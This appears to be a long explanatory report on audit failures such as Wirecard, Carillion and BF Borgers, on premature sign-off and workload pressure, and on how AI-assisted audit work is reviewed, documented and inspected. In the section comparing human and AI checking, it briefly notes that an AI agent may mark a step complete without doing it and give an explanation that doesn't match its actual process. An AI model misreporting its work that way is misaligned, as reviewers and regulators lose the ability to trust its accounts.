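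Germany's audit regulator, APAS, said it regards breaches of professional duty in the 2016 to 2018 Wirecard audits as proven, according to Crowdfund Insider's *EY, the Firm that Mishandled the Wirecard Audit, Banned in Germany* (2023). It fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on certain kinds of new audit clients for two years. The Independent noted that the decision was open to appeal.

In The National's *EY partner says firm fell victim to criminals at Wirecard*, an EY partner told the German parliament that a group of criminals had "managed to deceive everyone". EY has also pointed to Singapore's bank secrecy laws, which might explain why a confirmation was hard to get but don't make a screenshot any more reliable. KPMG was stricter in its 2020 special investigation of Wirecard. In its report, quoted by the NZ Herald, KPMG wrote that it hadn't received bank statements proving payments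 of about €1 billion and couldn't conclusively assess the bank confirmations sent to EY.

In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that an investor test case against EY over Wirecard was inadmissible, and the investors' lawyers now want to resume individual lawsuits (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026). The criminal court in Munich plans to give its verdict on 14 January (*WDH/Wirecard*, 2026).

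Software would have done little to prevent this failure. A tool that compared Wirecard's ledger with the trustee's documents would have found that they matched, just as Harwick's invented sales match its dispatch records.

### Carillion: warnings already in the file

KPMG's auditors had collected much of the evidence they needed at Carillion, a British construction and services company whose contracts included hospitals, roads and railways. KPMG signed a clean opinion on Carillion's 2016 accounts on 1 March 2017. In July and September that year, Carillion announced £1.045 billion of expected losses and other provisions, mostly on its contracts, and in January 2018 it went into liquidation.

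A construction company records revenue on an unfinished contract partly by forecasting what the whole job will cost and bring in. Managers make these forecasts, and an optimistic one can turn a loss into a profit. The FRC's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* reports that, on some of the largest contracts, KPMG didn't effectively challenge cost forecasts that often had no supporting evidence and conflicted with the contract's own record.

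In the 2016 audit, KPMG calculated that Carillion's exposure would be more than £250 million if its "higher risk" contracts went badly, and above £600 million with other notable contracts included. KPMG still accepted provisions of £50.1 million as reasonable. The provisions didn't have to match the exposure, which was for a bad case rather than an expected loss. But KPMG had done minimal work on whether the provisions were adequate, and the FRC found that the evidence didn't support KPMG's conclusion.

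The same thing happened with Carillion's pensions. KPMG's own actuaries warned that the assumptions would probably value the pension liabilities "at the extreme weak limit", but the audit team failed to respond. Moving some of those assumptions to the middle of the actuaries' range would have added at least £200 million to the liabilities.

KPMG tested specific contracts in detail but did very little work on the rest, which brought in more than £1.4 billion of revenue in 2016. A better tool might have helped there, because a model could have read all those contracts. It could also have flagged the optimistic forecasts, but KPMG had already identified the risky contracts without a model, and that warning had little effect.

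The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023) offers a partial explanation. Carillion was a very important client for KPMG and key members of the team, which put their objectivity at risk. The FRC found that most of the breaches were not intentional, deliberate or reckless. It fined KPMG £26.5 million for the 2014 to 2016 audits, reduced to £18.55 million for cooperation and admissions.

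The managers whose forecasts KPMG accepted have since faced action. According to the FRC's *Findings in relation to Mr Adam and Mr Khan* (2026), former Carillion finance directors Richard Adam and Zafar Khan admitted acting recklessly and without integrity in preparing the company's financial information. Neither admitted dishonesty, and the FRC didn't find any.

The review of the audit had failed too. The lead partner sometimes told the team to record that he had reviewed working papers without making sure that he had. The team finished some procedures more than six weeks after the partner had signed the opinion, but the file showed them as done before he signed. In a separate case, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, an auditor admitted causing or allowing others to mislead reviewers of KPMG's 2016 audit.

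### BF Borgers: a review on paper only

The American audit firm BF Borgers routinely produced false records of review. The SEC (2024) found that staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers regularly described planning meetings that had never taken place. They also recorded approvals by the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, and a second, independent reviewer, though neither had approved the work.

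Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers* describes how Borgers gave one staff member several usernames for the firm's audit software. That person signed each working paper as the staff auditor, the partner and the independent reviewer, all within seconds. The firm had no independent review for at least 1,625 public filings and disclosures between January 2021 and June 2023, including 336 annual filings.

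BF Borgers had 369 clients with public filings in that period, and at least three-quarters of the filings relied on audits or reviews that broke PCAOB standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million between them and accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The BF Borgers case was exceptional in its scale and intent, but anyone who read one of the firm's files would have found the signatures where they expected them. Details such as the times of the signatures exposed the method, but an ordinary reviewer has little reason to check these.

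Newer allegations suggest that these problems have continued. Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) reports a lawsuit in which a former EY partner alleges that the firm hasn't closed the gaps that the 2020 scandals exposed. Allegations in that lawsuit and a congressional report include fake documents given to auditors and a bribe offered to one of them.

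### Marking a step as done without doing it

Auditors have also admitted to signing for a required step without completing it or noting the omission, which researchers call premature sign-off. This is a smaller version of what happened at BF Borgers. For example, a trainee at Harwick might compare 45 invoices with their delivery records but sign for the planned 60.

In the 1970s the AICPA set up the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, for which John Rhode surveyed accountants about their working conditions. More than half said they had at some point signed off a required audit step without completing it. They most often blamed the time budget, the number of hours the firm allows for each part of an audit.

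That share is alarming, but it is hard to interpret because it counts anyone who has ever skipped a step. An auditor who skips one step in 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of having skipped at least one after signing off 1,000. Most auditors could therefore have skipped a step even if the profession completes 99.9% of them. Which steps they skip matters more, and a survey of this kind can't show whether those steps were trivial.

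Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, surveyed senior staff at three large firms in Ireland about a wider range of shortcuts, including accepting weak explanations from clients. These shortcuts were more common among auditors who found their budgets harder to meet. The same people reported both the pressure and the shortcuts, so some may have blamed the budget for choices they would have made anyway. Still, the finding agrees with the reason the American accountants gave.

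People may also hide misconduct from a researcher. One solution is for each respondent to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. If 65% answer "yes", about 50 points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, which implies that 30% of respondents committed the misconduct, although nobody can tell who they are.

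These surveys show that ordinary auditors who intended no fraud have signed for work they hadn't done when the budget was too small for it. The surveys are decades old and describe auditors who signed paper files, so they can't establish how often this happens in 2026.

### Long hours and fixed deadlines

Many companies have a December year end, so their auditors do most of the work in the same few months. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 700 auditors for *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*. On average, the auditors worked about five hours a week beyond the point at which they thought quality began to suffer. At the busiest time of year, the excess was often 20 hours a week.

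Those are opinions about quality, whereas López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, examined clients' accounts. Where an audit office had more of its work concentrated in the busy season, its clients' accounts showed more signs that managers had adjusted reported profits. Clients with December year ends may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't rule out, but the two studies' findings are consistent.

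According to the PCAOB's alert, this pressure could weaken an audit because auditors in a hurry may look for evidence that is easy to obtain instead of evidence that is relevant and reliable, or give too much weight to evidence that confirms what they expect. Beasley and colleagues suspected something similar in the SEC's cases. In many of them, auditors had identified a problem but apparently chose not to pursue it, perhaps because running over budget or missing a deadline could harm their pay and promotion.

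Automation could ease this pressure, but only if firms leave some of the saved time in the budget. Suppose a matching tool saves Harwick's auditor 400 hours and the firm cuts the budget by the same amount. If the tool also produces the 10,178 flagged entries described earlier, the team has 339 hours of new review work and no time budgeted for it.

### Penalised for finding nothing

Even an auditor with enough time may have a reason not to investigate. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, ran experiments in which experienced auditors evaluated a subordinate who had noticed something odd and spent extra time investigating it. In some versions the investigation uncovered a misstatement, and in others it found nothing wrong. The decision to investigate was equally justified in both, but evaluators rated the subordinate lower when no misstatement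 was found.

Psychologists call this the outcome effect, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. It is reasonable to give results some weight, since an auditor who repeatedly finds nothing may have poor judgement, but the subordinate in the experiment had followed up a genuine warning sign. Staff who expect a lower rating for following up such signs have a good reason to accept the client's explanation next time.

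This matters more when a tool chooses what to investigate, because so many flagged items are false positives. Only 1.8% of the entries on Harwick's list are wrong. An auditor who picks 20 of them at random and spends an hour on each has about a 70% chance of finding no errors. If ten equally careful auditors each did this, about seven would find none, and a supervisor who judges them by the errors they find would rate those seven below the other three.

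The same bias would favour the wrong settings for the tool. A perfect reviewer would find about one error every two hours at the original cut-off and about 11 an hour at the highest. A supervisor who rewards errors found per hour would therefore encourage the team to choose the highest cut-off, which leaves the most errors unflagged.

In the original experiments, a person noticed the warning sign, so the results don't show how supervisors would react to a tool raising the flag. They might be more forgiving, because the auditor can blame the tool for the wasted time, or they might lose patience sooner, after hundreds of false alarms.

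### Which remedies have worked

Remedies are hard to judge from enforcement cases, because an audit in which a review caught the error doesn't become a case. The BF Borgers case shows that a firm can fake reviews, but counting such firms wouldn't show how many errors genuine reviews prevent. Experiments can test a remedy directly, but they usually measure what auditors do in an hour with an invented company.

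#### Documentation

American standards require auditors to record important information that contradicts their conclusions, as well as the evidence that supports them. This gives a reviewer something to question, if the record is honest and somebody reads it. At Carillion, the warning about pensions was on record, but the team didn't respond to it.

Documentation can also become a substitute for thinking. 24/7 Wall St.'s *PCAOB Report* (2007) quotes the PCAOB's finding that auditors often documented their consideration of fraud "merely by checking off items" on standard checklists. The kind of documentation a firm requires may therefore matter more than the amount. Rasso (2015), in *Construal instructions and professional skepticism in evaluating complex estimates*, found that auditors were more skeptical about a complex estimate when they were told to document the broad picture instead of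 the details. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single experiment on one kind of judgement.

#### A second partner

In an engagement quality review, a partner or other qualified person outside the audit team evaluates the team's most important judgements before the firm issues its opinion. Someone who hasn't spent months with the client's managers should find it easier to question their explanations. But the reviewer usually starts from the team's own file, so they can miss a test that the team never considered, just as someone reading a model's summary can miss a clause that the model left out.

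Even when reviewers find a problem, it may also go unfixed. The PCAOB's alert describes a disciplinary case against EY in which the firm's internal quality reviewers questioned a company's accounting for its product returns reserve. Some of the partners involved accepted that the original justification didn't work, but helped put together another that was equally deficient and left the accounts unchanged.

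#### Fraud discussions

American and international standards require the audit team to discuss how the client might commit fraud. This remedy has better experimental support than the others. *Audit Team Brainstorming, Fraud Risk Identification, and Fraud Risk Assessment* (Carpenter, 2007) found that teams came up with more good ideas about possible fraud after meeting than individual members had beforehand. *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures in Response to Fraud Risk?* (Hoffman and Zimbelman, 2009) found that audit managers who brainstormed in groups chose more effective changes to their standard tests.

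Neither experiment shows that real teams catch more fraud, and the benefit depends on holding a proper discussion. BF Borgers recorded planning meetings that it never held. At Harwick, a useful discussion would include how a sales director who knows what the tool checks for could keep an entry off the list.

#### The revised fraud standard

ISA 240 (Revised), the international fraud standard, is meant to change how auditors choose and weigh evidence. It requires them not to favour evidence for or against managers' claims, which would clearly apply to the team that used only the outside price closest to the company's own. According to the IAASB's fact sheet, auditors must also evaluate, before the end of the audit, whether their assessment of fraud risks is still appropriate and whether they have enough evidence to respond to those risks.

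The standard also requires auditors to understand the company's whistleblower programme and every instance of fraud or suspected fraud they identify, though they then need not consider clearly inconsequential instances further. When they identify fraud or suspected fraud, they must document the results of their work, the significant judgements they made and the conclusion they reached.

The standard hasn't taken effect, so it hasn't been tested in an audit. There is reason to doubt that standing back will achieve much by itself. The requirement to do so builds on a similar one in ISA 330, and KPMG already had to weigh all its evidence when it accepted Carillion's provisions. The more specific duties are more promising, because a reviewer can more easily tell whether the team looked into a whistleblower's report than whether it kept an open mind.

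#### Pay and appraisal

None of those rules deals with the outcome effect, in which the person who should encourage skepticism discourages it. Both Beasley and colleagues and the PCAOB's alert recommend that firms look at how they appraise and pay their staff, but this isn't easy to put into practice. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism: A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) replicated the earlier finding, but its attempt to reduce the effect failed.

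A firm could have supervisors rate the decision to investigate before they learn the result, which would remove the information that causes the bias. This would be awkward in an audit where the supervisor follows the work daily. It might be easier with flagged items, since a supervisor could rate a random selection of the team's decisions with the results hidden.

### How far the comparison with people goes

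Much of this record is about reviewers, and it still applies when a machine prepares the work. A partner who depends on a client has the same reason to accept a convenient answer from a model as from a trainee. The automation bias described earlier is an additional risk.

Past failures of human checking are a weaker guide to the AI errors that reviewers need to catch. A trainee who signs for 60 invoices after comparing 45 knows they skipped 15. Fear of discipline may stop them, a larger time budget may remove the temptation, and a supervisor who asks may get the truth. An AI agent has no career to protect and doesn't get tired during the busy season. It may still mark a step as complete after failing to open a file, and a larger time budget won't necessarily prevent that. If the reviewer asks how it reached its answer, its explanation may be plausible without describing what it did.

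Errors also spread differently when audit teams share a tool. Suppose 100 audits each contain an unusual kind of contract, and each human team independently has a 5% chance of misreading it. On average, five audits will contain the mistake, and it is practically impossible for all 100 to contain it. If all the teams instead use one tool, and there is a 5% chance that it misreads every contract of that kind, the average is still five, but either no audit is affected or all 100 are. A reviewer who compares two teams' files might notice that human readers disagreed, but if the shared tool made the mistake, both files would contain the same wrong answer.

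A model's errors can be easier to study than a trainee's, though. A firm can run the same model on the same contract 100 times, then change one clause and run it again, which would be impractical with a trainee. If the model fails consistently, the firm can fix the fault for all its audits with one correction. It can't do that with trainees who sign off early, because each of them has to decide to stop.

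## Reviewing and signing off AI-assisted work

Suppose Nina Okafor, a second-year auditor, runs the contract reader on Harwick's 1,200 customer contracts. A manager will review her work, and the engagement partner, who is in charge of the audit, will review the main judgements that depend on it. An engagement quality reviewer from outside the team must agree before the firm releases its opinion. None of the four can pass responsibility to the software. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* states that British firms remain as accountable for their AI tools, and for the quality of their audits, as before.

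### From the staff member to the quality reviewer

Under *AS 1201*, the PCAOB's supervision standard, the manager should tell Okafor before the test what it is for, how much work to do and what might affect the results. Afterwards, the manager evaluates whether she performed and documented the work, whether it achieved its purpose, and whether the results support her conclusion. This test is meant to find contracts that transfer the pumps on arrival at the customer's site, because a late December sale under one of those may belong to the following year. The manager therefore needs to evaluate whether the tool found the right contracts, not only check that it ran.

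How closely the manager supervises depends on both the risk and the staff member's knowledge and skill. Okafor may be reliable with invoices but not know that the model tends to miss contract amendments, so she needs closer supervision on this test.

The engagement partner can ask others to help supervise but keeps primary responsibility. The partner must personally review enough of the file to determine that the team performed the audit as planned, made appropriate judgements on significant matters and obtained enough evidence for the opinion. The partner and anyone helping to supervise must finish their reviews before the firm releases its report.

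The PCAOB's *AS 1000* makes this supervision part of the partner's duty of professional care. According to the Federal Register (2024), the standard replaced a group of general standards that the PCAOB adopted from the AICPA in 2003. Under AS 1000, skeptical auditors consider their own possible bias as well as managers'.

ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing quality in an audit, is more specific about bias, and its explanatory material lists automation bias among the obstacles to skepticism. The text published by the PRC, the Philippine regulator of professions, also requires the partner to make sure that the team has enough time and to review the file at appropriate points during the audit. Timing is important when a tool does the work, because a partner who reads the tool's instructions in November can still have them changed. By February, the partner may have to choose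 between accepting the results and missing the deadline.

The PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires the quality reviewer to evaluate the team's significant judgements, including its response to significant risks, by talking to the team and reading parts of the file. The reviewer can't have led the same audit in either of the previous two years. Since auditors normally presume a fraud risk in revenue, the reviewer should look at how the team used the contract reader on revenue. The reviewer might not look at the tool if the team had used it on warehouse costs, where nobody had identified a significant risk.

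The reviewer may approve the release only if, after a careful review, they are not aware of a significant deficiency, such as too little evidence. Approval therefore doesn't mean that the audit has no deficiencies. ISQM 2, the international standard on these reviews, states that the review isn't intended to evaluate whether the entire audit complies with the standards (in the text published by ACAR, Cambodia's accounting regulator).

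### When the first person to see the work is already a reviewer

These rules were written for work that people prepare. ISA 220 (Revised) defines the audit team as partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures, so the AI contract reader isn't part of it. The file will name Okafor as the preparer, but her job has become more like a manager's, because she receives a finished answer and decides whether to accept it.

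Without the tool, Okafor might have read 60 contracts herself, and the manager might have reopened six. Every contract in the test would have had at least one human reader, whom the manager could ask about anything odd. With the tool, the test covers all 1,200 contracts, and the same people sign the file. If Okafor opens 60 and the manager reopens six of those, no one has read the other 1,140. Those contracts would have gone unread without the tool too, but they wouldn't have counted as tested.

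Some of the safeguards in the standards also depend on a human preparer. Under AS 1201, team members are responsible for raising concerns about significant accounting and auditing issues. Under *AS 1215*, the PCAOB's documentation standard, a team member who disagrees with a final conclusion should record the disagreement. A trainee who found a contract confusing might also mention it informally. A model may mark a contract as uncertain if its designers built in that option, but it won't revisit the contract later on its own.

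A firm can close much of this gap without waiting for a new rule. Okafor can read some of the contracts and record her own answers before she sees the model's, so the manager has a person's work to review as well. The manager also needs the firm's record of the tool's known weaknesses.

### What the file has to show

AS 1215 requires the audit file as a whole to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work and its conclusions, and to tell who performed and reviewed it and when. ISA 230, the international counterpart, has a similar test. The FRC's guidance *AI in audit* (June 2025) explains how British auditors might meet the ISA 230 test when they use AI.

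| Part of the record | What it should contain | Mainly from |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and why the team used it | FRC |
| Inputs | The data and any prompts, and how the team ensured that the data was complete and accurate | FRC |
| Tool version | The version of the tool and model, checked against the firm's approved list | FRC |
| Results | What the test found, including anything significant that contradicts the conclusion | PCAOB |
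| The auditor's own work | Who did it, when, and which documents they inspected | PCAOB |
| Conclusion | What the team concluded and how the tool's output led to it | Both |

In one example from the guidance, a retailer's auditor uses AI to find unusual journal entries. The tool flags some entries because their values are uncommon for their description and time of day. Those values turn out to be correct, so the team checks similar entries that the tool didn't flag and finds that they have the wrong descriptions, although the transactions are genuine. A file that recorded only the flagged entries would have omitted these errors. The team documents why it believes that none of the entries is fraudulent and that the wrong descriptions are confined to those it found.

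The FRC (2025) said the guidance adds no new requirements, and the guidance aims partly to prevent too much documentation. Firms can keep general information about a widely used tool at head office. A team that has checked every output of a research tool against the cited source may also need to write less about the tool, because the evidence then comes from the source.

Two other concessions are riskier. A team that runs a tool several times can judge whether to document every run or only the last, although an earlier run may have flagged many more items. The FRC also suggests that teams may not have to record the use of tools that don't perform audit procedures, such as software that drafts working papers.

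#### Fourteen days to complete the file

When the PCAOB adopted AS 1000, it also cut the time for assembling the final audit file from 45 days after the report's release to 14. The new limit applied first to firms with more than 100 listed clients, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and a year later to all other firms. If Harwick's auditor releases its report on 26 February 2027, the team has until 12 March to assemble the file, instead of 12 April. After that, the team can't delete anything from the file, and must record who made any addition, when and why.

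CPA Practice Advisor's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* reports that the PCAOB wants a shorter assembly period because it leaves less opportunity to alter the file improperly and could let inspections start sooner. Board member Christina Ho noted that electronic files take less time to complete than paper ones.

The shorter limit is sensible, but it does less to stop someone from inventing a missing test now that a language model can write one up in seconds. The team also has to save the model's output while the model is still available, because the firm must keep the file for seven years and the supplier may withdraw the model long before then.

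### Two notes on the same test

The two notes below describe the same test at Harwick. The first shows only that people approved it.

> For revenue delivery terms, I ran the firm's approved contract tool on all customer contracts, reviewed the output and followed up exceptions. I noted no issues and concluded that the results were satisfactory. Prepared by N. Okafor, 18 January 2027. Reviewed by M. Brandt, 22 January 2027.

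The second lets an outsider follow what happened.

> I used contract reader version 4.2 with standard prompt 17 to find contracts that transfer the pumps on arrival, so that we can test whether late December sales belong in 2026. I exported 1,200 contracts from Harwick's system on 11 January, agreed them to the customer list in the sales ledger, ran the tool once and saved the output. The tool classed 1,130 contracts as dispatch, 58 as arrival and 12 as unclear. I read the 58, which were all right, and the 12, of which five are arrival contracts. I also read 59 random contracts from the 1,130 before looking at the tool's answers. The tool had one wrong because it missed an amendment, so I read all 84 amended contracts among the 1,130 and found three more errors. The 55 unamended contracts in my sample were right. A list of the contracts I read is attached. Under the 67 arrival contracts,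 six sales recorded in December arrived in January. They total $310,000 and are on the list of misstatements. The sales director had told me that no contract used arrival terms. Up to about 55 of the 1,046 unamended contracts could still be wrong, which would be about $250,000 with five days' sales in transit. I read the contracts for all seven other sales above $250,000 that left after 26 December, and all transfer on dispatch. Apart from the $310,000, I found no sign that delivery terms have caused a material error in December sales. Prepared by N. Okafor, 18 January 2027. Reviewed by M. Brandt, 22 January 2027, who reopened ten contracts, including the four that the tool got wrong, and asked for the calculation of remaining risk.

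Okafor may have done the same work before writing the first note, but an outsider couldn't tell. That note leaves out what the exceptions were, how many she found and which contracts she opened. It shows that head office approved the tool and that Brandt approved the result, but it fails the experienced-auditor test.

Much of the second note's value is that an outsider can disagree with it. Okafor separated the amended contracts from the rest only after she had found an error in one of them. A strict reader might object that this resembles explaining the error away as a one-off, and might prefer to treat the sample as one error in 59. The upper limit would then be about 90 wrong contracts instead of 55, and the possible error about $400,000. The conclusion would still hold, because that is well below Harwick's performance materiality of $1.5 million. The same reader might ask where the five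 days came from, since pumps sent overseas could take weeks to arrive. The basis for that figure isn't in the note, and Brandt should have asked for it.

Brandt's comment goes further than the rules require. AS 1215 requires the reviewer's name and the date, while AS 1220 also requires a record of which documents the quality reviewer read. A manager's review would be easier to assess if managers also had to record which documents they read.

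#### Why the better note doesn't prove that anyone thought

A language model could write the second note from a template and the tool's output, including Brandt's comment. If the firm treats the drafting software as a tool that needn't appear in the file, readers won't be able to tell from the file who or what wrote the note. Detail used to be some evidence of effort because it took time to write, but it is much weaker evidence now. Auditors can also invent records without AI, as BF Borgers did when it documented planning meetings that never happened.

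Even an honest note may not accurately reflect the review. Okafor may have read the last 20 contracts while thinking about something else, and recorded the answer she expected the tool to give. She also wrote the note after reaching her conclusion, so it may make her reasoning look more orderly than it was.

Unlike "reviewed the output", the better note makes claims that somebody can test. Anyone who opens the four contracts will find out within minutes whether they have amendments and whether the tool classed them correctly.

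### How much judgement to hand over

Members of the PCAOB's board have disagreed publicly about which danger is more pressing. George Botic, a current board member who was acting chair until January 2026, has repeatedly warned about relying too much on AI. CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) reports that he told an AICPA conference in December 2025 that AI could "threaten auditors' professional skepticism and judgment", and cited an MIT study on critical thinking. The MIT study he cited in a later speech was about people writing essays with an AI assistant, so it is only indirect evidence about auditors.

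Botic said in the PCAOB's *In the Arena*, a speech to accounting academics in early 2026, that AI could free auditors to concentrate on work that needs skepticism, and that he didn't want standards to accidentally inhibit useful tools. But he also said that "the human must always be in the lead", because AI can't take responsibility for an audit opinion.

The PCAOB speech *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, given to students in April 2026, discusses how much thinking auditors should delegate. One example is an insurance company whose AI agent can pay or deny a claim without human involvement. The speech borrows a framework from a magazine article, in which automation suits tasks that need little judgement and where mistakes have minor consequences, while people remain necessary where tasks are both ambiguous and serious to get wrong. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but somebody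 first has to notice which tasks are ambiguous. For example, comparing Harwick's invoices with dispatch dates looks routine until a person reads a contract that transfers the pumps on arrival rather than on dispatch.

Christina Ho, then also a board member, was more worried about delay. In remarks published as the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), she argued that unclear standards could push firms back to "less effective manual methods" simply because they know how to show that those methods comply. She called for clear guidance, faster rule-writing with testing by the people affected, and inspectors trained to evaluate AI fairly. She accepted that firms need to govern AI for accuracy, bias and documentation, but thought rules could be proportionate to the risk.

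Jim Logothetis, the PCAOB's current chair, partly agrees with both views. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reports that he thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job and will make accounting stronger. He has also stressed the importance of human judgement, and told an audience that he was surprised by the PCAOB's own "lack of investment in technology", according to CFO Brew's *The PCAOB should not be a black box, chair says*. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he warned that the PCAOB could become obsolete unless it evolves over the next three to five years.

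The evidence on whether rules hold firms back is mixed. In 2024 the largest firms told the PCAOB's staff that its standards weren't preventing them from using generative AI. Smaller firms seem to have more difficulty. They tend to license tools from suppliers, who limit what they disclose about how the tools were built. The IAASB has also heard that leaders of smaller firms are reluctant to license such tools because they want to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Ho's argument is therefore strongest for small firms, and Botic's matters most where firms already use AI heavily. Guidance on documentation would help with both problems, because it would show firms how much documentation is enough and make it harder to pass off an approval as a review. The FRC has published such guidance, while the PCAOB has only planned it.

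### Learning to review without having done the work

Auditors have traditionally learned to review work by first doing it themselves. Under AS 1000, they should develop competence through education, training and properly supervised experience. In his April speech, Botic described how junior auditors performed basic tests while supervisors explained the reasons for them. If AI takes over those tests, new auditors may start at what used to be a senior's or even a manager's level. Botic questioned how they would then learn enough to review AI's work.

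He also suspects that audit firms are losing senior people. By his count, 12 of the 25 largest American accounting firms had taken private equity investment by January 2026, compared with none on the equivalent list for 2020. Senior partners often leave soon after such a deal, so there may be fewer people to train the remaining juniors.

Botic gave no figures for junior hiring or training, so this warning is plausible but unmeasured. Direct evidence may take years to appear, since somebody who joined a firm in 2026 might become a manager in about 2031. Today's managers learned to test by hand, so if they review well now, that won't show whether their successors will.

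One of the experiments described earlier found that experience still helped auditors who used generative AI to look for fraud risks. Another found that auditors who inherited a data test were less skeptical than those who had developed it. Neither experiment followed trainees over several years.

Juniors could also learn more quickly. Comparing a fiftieth invoice with its delivery record probably teaches very little. A trainee who works through Harwick's list of flagged journal entries meets about four real errors a day, which may be more than an earlier trainee saw in a week. But the tool can already detect all of these errors. Someone trained only on its lists gets no practice at recognising what it misses, such as a contract amendment that changes the delivery terms.

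Firms may also change whom they hire. Botic has heard of firms recruiting engineers, who know how to test systems and find weak points, and teaching them auditing on the job. These engineers could be very good at working out why a contract-reading tool fails, but they would still need to learn why the date a customer takes control of a pump affects revenue.

A firm can keep some basic testing because it provides both training and evidence. Okafor spent about 20 hours on her 59 contracts, at 20 minutes each. She learned how delivery terms work, and her work gave the audit an independent check that exposed a fault in the tool. A partner who thinks those hours duplicate the tool's work will probably cut them from next year's budget.

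## How regulators judge whether the checking was real

If the PCAOB selects Harwick's audit for inspection, its staff will probably open the file between April and August 2027, months after Okafor read her 59 contracts. By then the supplier may have updated the model, and Okafor may remember little about individual contracts. So the inspectors will have to rely mainly on the file to judge whether she checked the tool's answers or only accepted them.

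### What inspectors can and can't see

The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes how its staff inspect audit firms. Every year, they inspect firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and they inspect most other firms at least once every three years. They choose which audits to review and which parts of each one, and the firm has no say in either. They then read the working papers for those parts and interview the audit team. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more of the file. If they still suspect one, they send the firm a written comment form, and the firm can reply before the PCAOB decides what to report.

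Part I.A of the firm's inspection report covers the most serious findings about individual audits, which are deficiencies so significant that the PCAOB believes the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. Part I.B covers other breaches of the standards, and Part I.C covers breaches of the independence rules. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls and stays confidential if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months.

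A Part I.A finding is about the auditor's evidence, so the company's accounts may still be right. If Okafor had accepted the tool's answers on all 1,200 contracts without opening any, an inspector could find her work deficient even if Harwick had recorded every sale in the correct year.

The reverse can also happen, because inspectors have only what the auditor kept and what the company has published, with no direct access to the company's managers or books. An inspector who looks at the sales to Harwick's invented customer will see invoices that match dispatch records, as the auditor did. The inspector can ask why nobody wrote to the customer, but has no practical way to discover that the customer doesn't exist.

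The records the team keeps therefore limit what an inspector can check. If the file includes the 59 contracts, the inspector can reread some of them and compare the answers with Okafor's, but if it includes only her note, the inspector has to trust what she wrote. Some auditors also tamper with the file. In February 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred audit partner Heber Maughan for altering working papers before giving them to inspectors in two inspections, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026).

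### The deficiency rates

The most quoted result of an inspection is the share of reviewed audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The PCAOB published the 2025 results for the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, compare them with results from the two previous years.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
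|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*). Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the rate fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024 (PCAOB, *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities*, 2025). PCAOB staff reported in October 2026 that a broad range of firms had continued to improve in 2025 (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026).

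These percentages don't show what share of a firm's audits are deficient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors chose 48 of the 64 PwC audits reviewed because of their risk and only 12 at random. A specialist team chose the other four to examine particular topics. The report warns that the sample is not representative and that results may not be comparable between years or firms.

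PwC's figures don't clearly show that choosing risky audits for inspection makes a firm look worse than it is. Over three years, inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 20 of the 139 audits they chose for risk (14%) and in six of the other 46 (13%). But 46 audits are too few to settle the question. If all 46 had been picked at random, the true deficiency rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 26%.

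The rate could also understate the problem, because inspectors read only part of each audit. They looked at revenue in 49 of PwC's 64 audits in 2025 but at inventory in only 12. An audit with sound work on revenue and poor work on inventory would usually count as clean.

Random selections would give a better estimate if the PCAOB reported them separately and combined several years of results. Whitehouse (2015) quotes James Doty, then the PCAOB's chair, asking whether some randomization could support better inferences about "how pervasive audit deficiencies may be".

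### Better audits or gentler inspections

The 2025 figures have divided opinion because the regulator changed at the same time as the results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of the Big Four's latest improvement happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and of EY's at 1 in 6,000. EY's figure is less striking than it looks because the blog singled EY out after seeing which firm had improved most. Still, the combined improvement is too large for luck to be a good explanation. The calculation doesn't show whether audits got better, the selected files were easier, or inspectors were more lenient.

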